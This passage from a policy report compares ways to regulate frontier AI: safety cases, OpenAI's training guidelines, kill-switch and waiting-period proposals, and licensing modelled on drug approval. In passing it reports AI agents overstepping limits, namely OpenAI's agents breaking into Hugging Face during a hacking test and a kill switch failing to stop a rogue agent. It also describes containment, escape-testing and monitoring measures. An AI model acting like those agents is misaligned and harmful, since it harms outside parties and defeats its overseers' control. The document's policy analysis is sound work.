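The other main advantage is that methods can change without a change in the law. The law might require only that the developer show the risk is below a certain limit. If researchers find a better way to detect deception, developers can use it in their next safety case, and reviewers can question those who still use the old method. Buhl and colleagues add that a developer can also choose methods that suit a particular system, which matters when one model is a chatbot and another runs unsupervised for days.

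Writing a safety case may improve a developer's decisions even if no regulator reads it. A framework can contain a threshold that everyone in the company has stopped questioning. The writer has to explain why a model below that threshold is safe, and may discover that nobody in the company knows why.

The AI Security Institute has used safety cases as a research tool. It put them on its research agenda in 2024, and its researchers have since published templates and sketches, some for systems more dangerous than any that existed at the time. When they reach a claim that nobody has evidence for, they have found a research problem. For example, Hilton and colleagues list as an open problem how far current training methods give models an incentive to deceive.

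This approach assumes that the reviewer can tell whether an argument is sound or only well written. Buhl and colleagues count the lack of review capacity, in companies and in government, among the main obstacles. A weak reviewer facing a large developer would be worse off with a safety case than with a checklist, because almost anyone can see when a checklist item hasn't been completed.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

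The most detailed attempt by a developer to use safety cases is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for frontier reinforcement learning published on 28 September 2026. The company says that no such training run should continue without structured safety documentation.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, gives the fullest account of the procedure, in Chinese. The training team writes a case explaining how it keeps training from rewarding bad behaviour, how it contains the model, and how it monitors the model while it runs. Another member of staff then looks for weaknesses in the case, assesses the risk separately, and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer.

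The case next goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run, so one leader's doubts are enough to stop it. The leader in charge of the run is personally responsible for the case, and the company takes safety into account in performance reviews.

Once training has started, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. Under an earlier version of this rule, which Help Net Security reported in August, teams were expected to pause the activity themselves if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. The automatic version works even when the person on call is asleep, but it doesn't help if someone answers the alert promptly and misjudges it.

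OpenAI also plans to pause every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security hole, might invalidate a case. Its internal oversight bodies can read the cases, and auditors must get enough access to check whether the claims in them are true. After a serious incident, the company should publish what it found and how it will change its practice.

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doesn't claim to have reached the standard of other industries. It says that AI is hard to assess as rigorously as aviation or nuclear power because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody designed. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

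Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but wanted more people to have a veto, including the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power isn't confined to one level of management. He would also count a model's attempt at something forbidden as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. I think he is right, because a blocked attempt is as informative about the model's dispositions as a successful one. His larger concern is that completing everything on OpenAI's list, which covers only the risks its writers thought of, would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

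### What OpenAI says is now in use

In a post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI describes safety cases as a process it has introduced. Seven weeks earlier, it had called them an aspiration. Both descriptions can be true if OpenAI now writes safety cases without claiming that they would satisfy an aviation regulator.

The post divides a model's life into research, internal use and outside use, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape its containment so that it can find the gaps first. It monitors frontier models in most settings inside and outside the company, including every internal use that involves tools.

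If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A system called the Control Room can also cut off the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. According to IT之家, it does this from the servers that run the models, so it doesn't rely on each research team to build its own off switch.

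In a safety case, each of these concrete measures could support a claim about containment, but a reviewer would still want to see test results. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until he resigned, has pointed to an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

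The post is vaguer about who makes the final decision. According to the post, an internal advisory group "may" review the company's decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Everyone with a veto under the September guidelines works for OpenAI. The company has adopted the written argument and some internal review, which is an advance on publishing test results, but it has not given anyone outside the company the final decision.

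### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, made the best-known criticism of the method in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is and explain away the rest. Safety cases invite this confirmation bias because their writers state the conclusion, as the top claim, before they start. Leveson would instead have analysts look for ways the system could become dangerous.

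The invented developer could easily make this mistake. After 300 failed attempts at misuse, its team has a result that supports the claim it wants to make. Hiring better attackers would cost money and could only make the result look worse.

Defenders of safety cases can partly answer Leveson's objection by replying that a good review process supplies the missing hostile scrutiny. Reviewers assume at the start that the system is unsafe, and OpenAI's written dissent gives one person the job of attacking the argument. But a dissenter who begins with the training team's document will more easily spot a weak claim than a danger the document never mentions. To answer the objection fully, the company would need someone to search for dangers before the team writes its case, with enough time and access to find them.

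Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has raised a related worry about frontier AI. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is largely a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that his objection applies to the thin versions AI researchers have proposed so far.

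### The Nimrod safety case

The most damaging example for the method is the loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft flown by Britain's Royal Air Force. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot duct. The design had contained this danger for decades, and the Nimrod's safety case, completed the year before, was supposed to find such dangers.

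The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss of the Nimrod aircraft for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. BAE Systems had prepared the safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. He also found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. He concluded that a competent safety case would have caught the fire risk and prevented the loss.

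The Nimrod safety case had an argument, evidence and an independent adviser, but the process still failed. Each party could be reassured by the others' involvement. Frontier developers may be tempted to take similar reassurance from the millions of people who have used an earlier model without disaster.

The usual reply is that bad work caused the failure, and that Haddon-Cave's own conclusion shows how much a good safety case could have done. He wanted to keep the method but make the documents shorter and call them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would stay focused on danger. Feakins and colleagues note that the ministry later considered risk cases and rejected them. They criticise AI researchers for reviving the idea as a supplement to safety cases when it was meant to replace them.

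This defence is weakened by how slowly the armed forces fixed the problem. A decade after *The Nimrod Review*, the Military Aviation Authority reported that its audits had found robust safety cases to be "poorly defined and understood", especially when the ministry was buying new equipment. People used the term inconsistently and often treated the safety case as a matter for the equipment team alone. The authority responded in 2019 by revising its rule and writing a manual. The ministry found this difficult even with decades of experience and 14 deaths to learn from, so AI companies and their regulators should not expect to get it right in their first few years.

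### The missing evidence on accidents

Nobody has shown in a controlled comparison that safety cases reduce accidents, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for the method. It is recognised good practice in Britain, and surveys find that most practitioners consider it effective. But practitioners have built their careers on it and would have difficulty noticing if it did nothing.

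It is hard to test whether safety cases prevent the accidents that matter most, because those accidents are rare. Suppose that 100 plants each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident every year. Together they would have about one accident a decade, or one every two decades if safety cases halved the risk. Over ten years, a researcher would usually see zero or one accident with or without safety cases, and could not tell which system was better. Regulators also tend to introduce safety cases after a disaster, along with new inspectors and bigger budgets, so before-and-after comparisons in industries such as offshore oil are hard to interpret.

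A supporter can fairly point out that the same problem affects every other way of preventing rare catastrophes. The lack of evidence is no reason to prefer a checklist or a licence, unless those have better evidence behind them. But it does weaken the common argument that nuclear plants and railways already use safety cases, because that use shows that regulators found them acceptable and companies could produce them, not that they made anyone safer.

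### How the AI versions depart from established practice

Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York's safety research community, support safety cases but criticise how AI researchers have adapted them. They argue that if the method deserves trust because other industries have used it, AI developers have to use the same method. A developer that uses the name without the practices can't cite those industries' experience as a reason for trust.

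Their main complaint, which leads to several others, is that AI safety cases concentrate on tests just before release. Engineers in established industries start the safety case when they start designing the system, and maintain it until they take the system out of service. A frontier AI developer who started this early might change the training data or methods to limit the model's dangerous knowledge about weapons, or decide against a new type of model because its reasoning would be harder for people to read. These choices are much more expensive to reverse once the model is finished and waiting for release.

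Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments themselves. One published template goes straight from the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack to the evidence, without explaining why the evidence establishes the claim. Some researchers propose separate safety cases for parts of the process, such as the first stage of training, but Feakins and colleagues object that dangers can arise from how the stages interact. They also reject the suggestion, which they attribute to Hilton and colleagues, that arguments about a company's culture matter only for weak systems. They argue that the more dangerous a model is, the more its safety depends on the organisation around it.

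OpenAI's guidelines partly answer these criticisms. They apply during training, require a record of how the developer shaped the model's behaviour, and make named leaders responsible. But a safety case for reinforcement learning alone still covers only one stage of a longer process. The November post covers more stages, with a review at each, but whether anyone examines the whole process depends on how the company connects those reviews. Robinson's account also gives reason for concern about culture. He says that OpenAI tends to fix problems after they appear, and that it and other developers work with far less redundancy and rigour than the nuclear and aviation industries.

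AI researchers can reasonably argue that tests of the finished product have to count for more in AI than in aviation. An aircraft engineer can calculate the load on a wing before anyone builds it, and can explain afterwards why it held. Nobody can yet predict in the same way what a model will be able to do, or will tend to do, after a given course of training, so a developer could document years of careful decisions and still not know whether they had worked. This is a good reason to test heavily, but it doesn't excuse leaving out the earlier decisions, especially whether to build a particular kind of model at all.

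In a 2024 paper on AI safety cases, Clymer and colleagues suggest turning arguments that have proved reliable into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues think this defeats the purpose, because a safety case should change with the system and a standard stays fixed. But a regulator that has read twenty cases built on the same safeguard will know something about when that safeguard works. Writing that knowledge into a rule would spare the next developer from arguing the point again and give the regulator something much easier to check.

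## Fixed prescriptive rules

A prescriptive rule is easy to check because its author has already decided what developers must do. Suppose a law required the developer of the invented model to keep the yearly risk of a catastrophic cyberattack below 1 in 10 million. That is a goal-setting rule, and someone would have to judge whether the developer's evidence was good enough. If the law instead required the developer to be able to shut the model down within 60 seconds, an inspector could time a shutdown. The rule's author still has to use judgement, but only once, when choosing the 60-second limit. If the author chooses badly, every developer has to follow the same bad rule.

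Inspectors can check a prescriptive rule by running a test, reading a log or comparing two dates, but only if the rule makes clear which models it covers and what counts as compliance. Some rules proposed in 2026 would be simple to check, while others would need a panel of scientists.

### An off switch

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers to have the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off one user or all of them, and shut the system down completely. It covers systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and applies only to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

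After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use its switch. The company would have to confirm that it had complied, and the department would then verify this through an audit, remote data or an inspection. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

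Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The hypothetical developer earns about $5.5 million a day, so defying an emergency order could cost it more than three times its daily revenue. Small violations and technical defects wouldn't count if the company corrected them within 30 days.

Under the bill, the Secretary would still have to judge whether an incident had occurred and what response was proportionate. The bill also sets no time limit for a shutdown, though the department could add one in the detailed rules. OpenAI says it can cut off its research models within 35 seconds, so a strict limit may be practical.

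### A wait before AI helps build AI

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to build better ones. Developers would not be allowed to use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models for its first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

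If the hypothetical developer finished such a model on 1 March, a 60-day rule would keep the model out of capability research until 30 April. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own new models. In this example, that wait would end on 15 March. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

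In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates how long these rules would delay AI progress. In his model, the 60-to-90-day wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14 days applied throughout this period of rapid progress, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic also postponed one large training run by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue meanwhile.

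These figures are medians from a speculative model with wide uncertainty. Lifland also assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he acknowledges is generous. Amodei's version applies only to significantly more capable models, so a developer could try to avoid the wait by upgrading in small steps. An inspector would have to decide when several small steps added up to a significant one.

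Developers also don't have to do anything useful during the wait. A company could let 60 days pass without looking for dangerous behaviour in the new model. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposed periods were "too fast", according to Common Dreams. He thinks the industry could still get dangerously close to AI that improves itself without human involvement.

### A ban on superintelligence

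A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass Congress and reports that some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

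The argument for a ban is that developers should not be allowed to build such a system if they can't show how to control it. A ban also means the government doesn't have to negotiate over each model. Amodei thinks stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also argues that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. Sanders replies that the United States and China could negotiate limits, as Reagan and Gorbachev did on nuclear weapons.

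A ban has the simplest wording of these proposals, but inspectors would find it the hardest to apply. Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of domains or tasks, which could arguably have included models already on sale. The bill they introduced later in September covered only systems that exceed human abilities across most domains, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

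Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity, whatever its other abilities. No one can safely observe that capability in full, so inspectors would have to infer it from tests. A developer might also discover only after training that its system was illegal. The temporary pause would be easier to enforce, provided the law defined "advanced" by something inspectors could measure before training.

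### Why supporters prefer a plain rule

When a rule is precise, both the company and the authorities can tell when someone has broken it. If a log shows that the hypothetical developer used its new model to improve a successor on 20 March, the developer broke the 60-day rule. A court can decide this from the log, whereas in a dispute over a safety case it would have to choose between experts who disagree about how an AI model behaves. A regulator with a small staff can also enforce the rule without having to win an argument against the company's best scientists. But the regulator needs access to the log, and developers keep their internal use of models private.

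A common rule also removes much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei recommends for everyone. Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment, but one would expect such a gap if a company acting alone can't be as cautious as a whole industry acting together. A legal waiting period would make each American developer wait as long as its domestic rivals, though it wouldn't bind developers abroad.

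Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that relying on judgement is dangerous when nobody knows how to judge. He says that no one can yet make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, while the pressure to continue is enormous. Auditors would therefore probably approve dangerous models, and companies would carry on with official approval. Westover would prefer a temporary ban on using models less than six months old for AI research, or a cap on the computing power used for that research.

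He also thinks acting now makes a promise more credible. Rivals have little reason to believe a company that says it will stop when its models become dangerous, but they can see when a company has already slowed down. If everyone waits until the danger is obvious, governments may have too little time to reach an agreement.

Some supporters of fixed limits admit that a fixed wait would hold back a safe model as long as a dangerous one. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* accepts that a well-run regime based on each company's level of risk would be ideal, because it could let developers advance when they had a strong safety case. But the group worries that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse a regime that depends on subjective assessments of risk.

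### Which duties are ready for rules

Schuett and colleagues also start from how little is known about frontier AI, but they reach almost the opposite conclusion. They recommend that governments begin mainly with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure. Regulators and third parties would closely monitor developers' compliance while governments urgently built up their own expertise. Some requirements could be specific rules from the start, and more should probably become specific over time.

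They use their framework to set an upper limit on how specific a requirement should be and to decide who should specify it. They apply it to nine safety practices, including model evaluations, incident and vulnerability reporting, and the protection of model weights. A specific rule fits when the regulator knows which action will achieve its aim and this is unlikely to change soon, while a principle fits when the regulator knows the aim but not the best way to reach it. One specific rule they mention, which could soon be out of date, is a requirement to fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method based on people's ratings of a model's answers.

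Applied to duties discussed so far, this reasoning suggests roughly the following division.

| Duty | Form that fits now | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents by a deadline | Rule | The deadline doesn't depend on how the model works |
| Keep a working off switch | Rule | An inspector can test it, and the developer can choose the engineering |
| Protect model weights from theft | Rules for basic security, a principle beyond that | Ordinary computer security has mature standards, but stopping a determined government is much harder |
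| Test for dangerous abilities | A rule that testing takes place, a principle for how | Good tests change as models improve |
| Prevent a model from deceiving its developer | Principle | Nobody has a method that works reliably |

Schuett and colleagues base their advice on seven assumptions. They assume that risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators lack expertise and information. Finally, they assume that regulators are still better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with the uncertainty. Several of these assumptions describe a young field, so the case for rules should strengthen as evidence accumulates. Schuett and colleagues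 say that anyone who rejects the assumptions may reasonably want more rules immediately.

Westover in effect rejects the assumption that regulators can assess companies' practices. If regulators can't tell whether a developer's methods are adequate, they can do little to enforce a principle. But the two sides are mostly talking about different kinds of rule. A regulator has to know that a particular safety method works before requiring it, but to require a six-month wait it only has to believe that the benefits of extra time outweigh the drawbacks. Not knowing which methods work is therefore a good reason to avoid requiring a particular one, and may be a good reason to require a wait.

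The length of the wait is also hard to justify. On the same day in November, Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days and Westover suggested six months. Neither period is based on a measurement of how long safety work takes. A legislature could still choose a number, as it does with speed limits, but it would need a way to change the number when experience showed it was wrong.

### Offshore oil under rules and safety cases

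Offshore oil offers a comparison because Britain moved from detailed rules to safety cases after the Piper Alpha disaster, while the United States kept relying mainly on detailed rules. On 6 July 1988 the night shift on the North Sea platform started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas condensate leaked and exploded, and 167 people died. The operator had a permit system meant to prevent this kind of mistake, and a government inspector had visited the platform the month before.

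Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found in his 1990 report that the inspections had been too superficial to test how well the operator managed safety. He also thought detailed regulations could lead companies to put compliance ahead of safety more broadly. Regulations adopted in 1992 required operators to have a safety case for each installation and to get it accepted by the Health and Safety Executive.

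In the United States, the Minerals Management Service regulated offshore drilling mainly through specific requirements for equipment and procedures. On 20 April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, and killed 11 people. Before the blowout, the crew had misread a negative pressure test, a critical step that shows whether a well is keeping oil and gas out. The presidential commission on the disaster reported in *Deep Water* (2011) that federal rules neither required this test nor explained how to interpret it.

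The regulator had also failed to enforce an existing rule. Operators had to submit evidence that a blowout preventer, the device meant to seal a well in an emergency, could cut through the drill pipe. The official who approved BP's drilling application testified that he had not asked for that evidence.

The commission's figures appear to support Europe's approach. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high for offshore workers in American waters as for those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. That overlap makes it harder to argue that the higher death rate was just an inherent risk of the industry.

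But the figures can't show that safety cases made the difference. Norway, one of Europe's largest producers, sets goals for operators without using British-style safety cases. American and European waters also differed in their mix of installations and contractors, their inspectors and workers' role in safety. The Minerals Management Service both collected oil revenue and policed safety, a conflict of interest that had little to do with how it wrote rules. After Piper Alpha, Britain separated those jobs at the same time as it introduced safety cases.

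Comparing Britain before and after 1988 is inconclusive too, because its detailed database of offshore oil and gas leaks began in 1992, and researchers have no matching record from before the reform. Death rates are also a poor measure of disaster risk, since most fatal accidents at work involve falls, vehicles or heavy equipment. On the day of the Deepwater Horizon blowout, visiting managers were on the rig partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that caused anyone to miss a day's work. The years from 2004 to 2009 include neither Piper Alpha in 1988 nor Deepwater Horizon in 2010.

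Both countries used more than one kind of rule afterwards. In 1989, before Cullen had finished his inquiry, Britain required emergency shut-off valves on the pipelines connected to its platforms, without waiting for each operator to argue about whether it needed one. Gas from such pipelines had fed the Piper Alpha fire. In 2010 the United States issued stricter rules on well design and testing, and separately required offshore operators to adopt safety management systems.

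### Following the rule and missing the danger

The main objection to prescriptive rules is that a company can obey all of them and still be dangerous. This could easily happen under the Kill Switch Act, whose definition of a serious incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face. The government might argue that the agents had left the test once they reached another company's systems, but OpenAI could reply that the whole attack took place during a test. The bill would also exclude a developer that had not yet offered the model to anyone else.

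Even without these exclusions, a switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it, and OpenAI recognised its own agents' attack too late. A switch also can't stop a stolen copy of the model running on other computers.

Companies may also write documents mainly to satisfy an inspector. On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as the real one. He supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that a law could describe their contents precisely enough to stop a company from gaming them. It is much easier to write a rule that requires a report than one that makes the company change how it trains its models in response.

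Supporters can answer that a few fixed minimums can supplement a safety case, a licence or a company's own framework without covering every danger. In the invented model's claim tree, the developer had no evidence that staff would notice a successful attack and cut off access before serious harm. A law requiring surprise shutdown drills would produce evidence about whether staff could cut off access. The developer would still have to show that they would notice the attack, and a regulator could concentrate its limited expertise on that harder question.

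Fixed rules work best as minimum requirements for measures that almost any safe developer would need, such as an off switch, a deadline for reporting incidents and basic protection against theft. A waiting period is harder to justify as a minimum because it delays every model, dangerous or not. Legislators could still include one if they decided that the risk of moving too fast was worse than the delay.

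Companies may do only the minimum that rules require, especially if compliance protects them in court. Amodei argues that AI companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they followed every rule. Under that standard, a developer that passed its shutdown drill could still lose a lawsuit for ignoring a danger the drill didn't test.

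## Licensing and approval before release

Licensing lets officials refuse a release before it causes harm, whereas a lawsuit can punish a developer only afterward. In principle, licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, but in practice this depends largely on what officials ask for and whether they can judge the answer. In June 2026 the American government stopped a frontier model without having settled either question.

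### A licence for a firm, a training run or a release

A government can license the firm. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators all need such licences, and the authority looks mostly at the organisation, such as its security, its record and the people in charge. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers, not particular models or their uses. That doesn't require a licence, but a firm licence fits their reasoning because it covers everything the developer does, including work on models it never sells. The weakness of licensing firms is that a well-run firm can still build a dangerous model.

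If officials must approve a training run before it starts, a refusal costs the developer less because it hasn't yet paid most of its computing bill. But a model's abilities are so hard to predict before training that officials would have to judge the developer's plan for containing the model, monitoring it, and deciding when to stop. Under OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, the company's own leaders are supposed to make roughly this judgement.

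An authority that approves releases can examine the finished model, which is the best evidence available. But approval at this stage comes too late to prevent harms that occur before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a thief can steal a model while it awaits its licence.

A government can both license developers and require approval for each model. Similarly, an airline needs a certificate to operate, and each type of aircraft it flies needs its own certificate.

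### How drug approval works

Most proposals for licensing AI models borrow from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company with a new drug first sends the agency its laboratory and animal results, and may start testing on people if the agency doesn't object within 30 days. Phase 1 usually tests the drug on 20 to 100 people, mainly to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests it on up to several hundred patients for signs that it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment, typically in 300 to 3,000 patients. The results of each phase have to justify the risk of exposing more people in the next.

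Before phase 3, the company and the agency normally agree on an endpoint, the outcome that will decide whether the drug worked, such as the share of patients alive after five years. If they chose it after the trial, the company could search dozens of measurements and report the most favorable one. When the trial is over, FDA reviewers examine the data and approve or refuse the drug for a particular use. The agency can withdraw approval later.

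The FDA's veto used to be weaker. Until 1962, a company could start selling a drug if the agency didn't object within a fixed period, normally 60 days. In 1960, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She had no proof that it was dangerous, but she kept replying that the evidence of safety was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period, until doctors abroad connected the drug with severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress then changed the law to require the FDA's explicit approval before a drug could be sold, and to make companies show in well-controlled studies that their drugs worked.

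### Which parts carry over to AI

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell asked in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) whether FDA-style approval regulation would suit frontier models. They define approval regulation as a required minimum of testing combined with a licence that depends at least partly on the results. They think simply copying the FDA would suit AI poorly.

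One difficulty in licensing a general-purpose model is defining the product. A drug is a particular substance for a particular disease, but a general-purpose model has no particular use, and its developer can change it with more training, new tools or different safeguards. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that favours approval regulation, notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices using AI by May 2024. These are easier to review because each device has a stated medical purpose and reviewers can count how often it fails at it. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are much harder, because an authority could reasonably call them one product or two. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, they are the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5.

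Carpenter and Ezell also point to uncertainty about the harms. Researchers have no agreed list of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, let alone probabilities for them, so a trial would have no obvious endpoint. Drug trials also miss rare side effects. One that affects 1 patient in 10,000 will not appear in about three-quarters of trials with 3,000 patients. The FDA can tolerate this because such harm usually appears one patient at a time, and it can withdraw the drug. An AI catastrophe may happen in a single incident, with no earlier cases to warn the regulator.

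A drug mostly harms the person who takes it, and people in trials have agreed to the risk. Carpenter and Ezell note that harm from AI may spread from one place to another, which makes it harder to assume that a small early trial is safe. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to the risk of OpenAI's test. Carpenter and Ezell add that several companies may share the work of training, adapting and running a model, so a licence for one of them may cover only part of the danger.

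They still expect governments to learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better evaluations, and think this could remove some of the obstacles to approval. Two parts of the drug model already apply fairly well to AI. A developer can widen access in stages, from its own staff to vetted organisations and then the public, and a veto has force over any product that a company wants to sell. But AI has no agreed endpoint, so nobody can say when a developer has earned the next stage.

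### The case for a veto

Fines and lawsuits deter a company when it can pay for the harm it does. The invented developer earns $2 billion a year, so it would need a century of revenue to pay for a $200 billion disaster that its model contributed to. Since bankruptcy is the worst that can happen to it, a $200 billion disaster should worry its shareholders about as much as a $20 billion one. No payment can compensate people who have died. Harm of that kind has to be prevented, which requires someone to decide whether a model can be released before it is.

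A veto also gives a developer a reason to pay for tests it might fail. Under a licence that requires a full argument, the invented developer can't sell anything while three of the four claims in its safety case lack evidence. If the model would bring in $2 million a day, a $20 million study that shortened the review by 30 days would earn back three times its cost. Drug companies pay for phase 3 trials for the same reason.

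Competition is another reason to require approval. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers can already see the risk rising in their own systems but struggle to act on it alone. It proposes allowing a release only after the system has been found safe under minimum standards set by government. Like a common waiting period, this rule would also bind a cautious developer's domestic rivals.

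*Radical Optionality* accepts that precaution is appealing when harm may be irreversible, but argues that a policy based on uncertainty about the risks gives regulators little guidance about what to regulate. Strict rules may also push development into countries with less oversight.

Wrongly refusing approval also does harm, though the harm is harder to see. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro accepts that worries about hacking are legitimate but thinks pre-approval is the wrong response. Even Amodei, who wants a veto over AI, complains about the FDA. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says drug candidates usually take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, and he wants that time cut. For AI, he prefers the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which delegates part of aircraft certification to manufacturers'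 own staff.

### What a licensing agency would need

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examined whether the American government could run four kinds of AI regulation: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. In their summary for Stanford HAI, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, they write that licensing requires a dedicated agency, as well as clear eligibility criteria or standards for testing before release, and that setting this up would take months, if not years.

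They also worry that licensing could leave the market to a handful of rich companies and obstruct useful safety research by everyone else. A large company can hire a compliance department and wait out a long review, while a university group or a start-up may have to give up. Exempting small developers would reduce this problem but would not help a serious new competitor that had just become large enough to need a licence.

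Guha and colleagues say that many of these objections also apply to registration, disclosure and auditing. For example, an agency that can't judge a licence application will also learn little from a disclosed safety framework. The objections therefore don't automatically favour a lighter regime.

An agency also needs legal power. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, conclude that the First Amendment may give a model's algorithms or outputs some protection but doesn't rule out regulation. They warn that a licensing scheme must also satisfy administrative law, including limits on an agency's authority. Six months after their paper, the Commerce Department used an export law to require a licence for a frontier model.

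### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump backed away from signing an order on AI and cybersecurity in May because of concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). He signed it on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer passed it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30.

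*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gives several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer a model for assessment, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose the first trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

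So the scheme was legally voluntary. But the law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), saw "mandatory implications" in it, and described the review window and classified benchmarks as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Ten days later, before the agencies' 60 days were up, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not separate them from other users at short notice, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. This account comes from the law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

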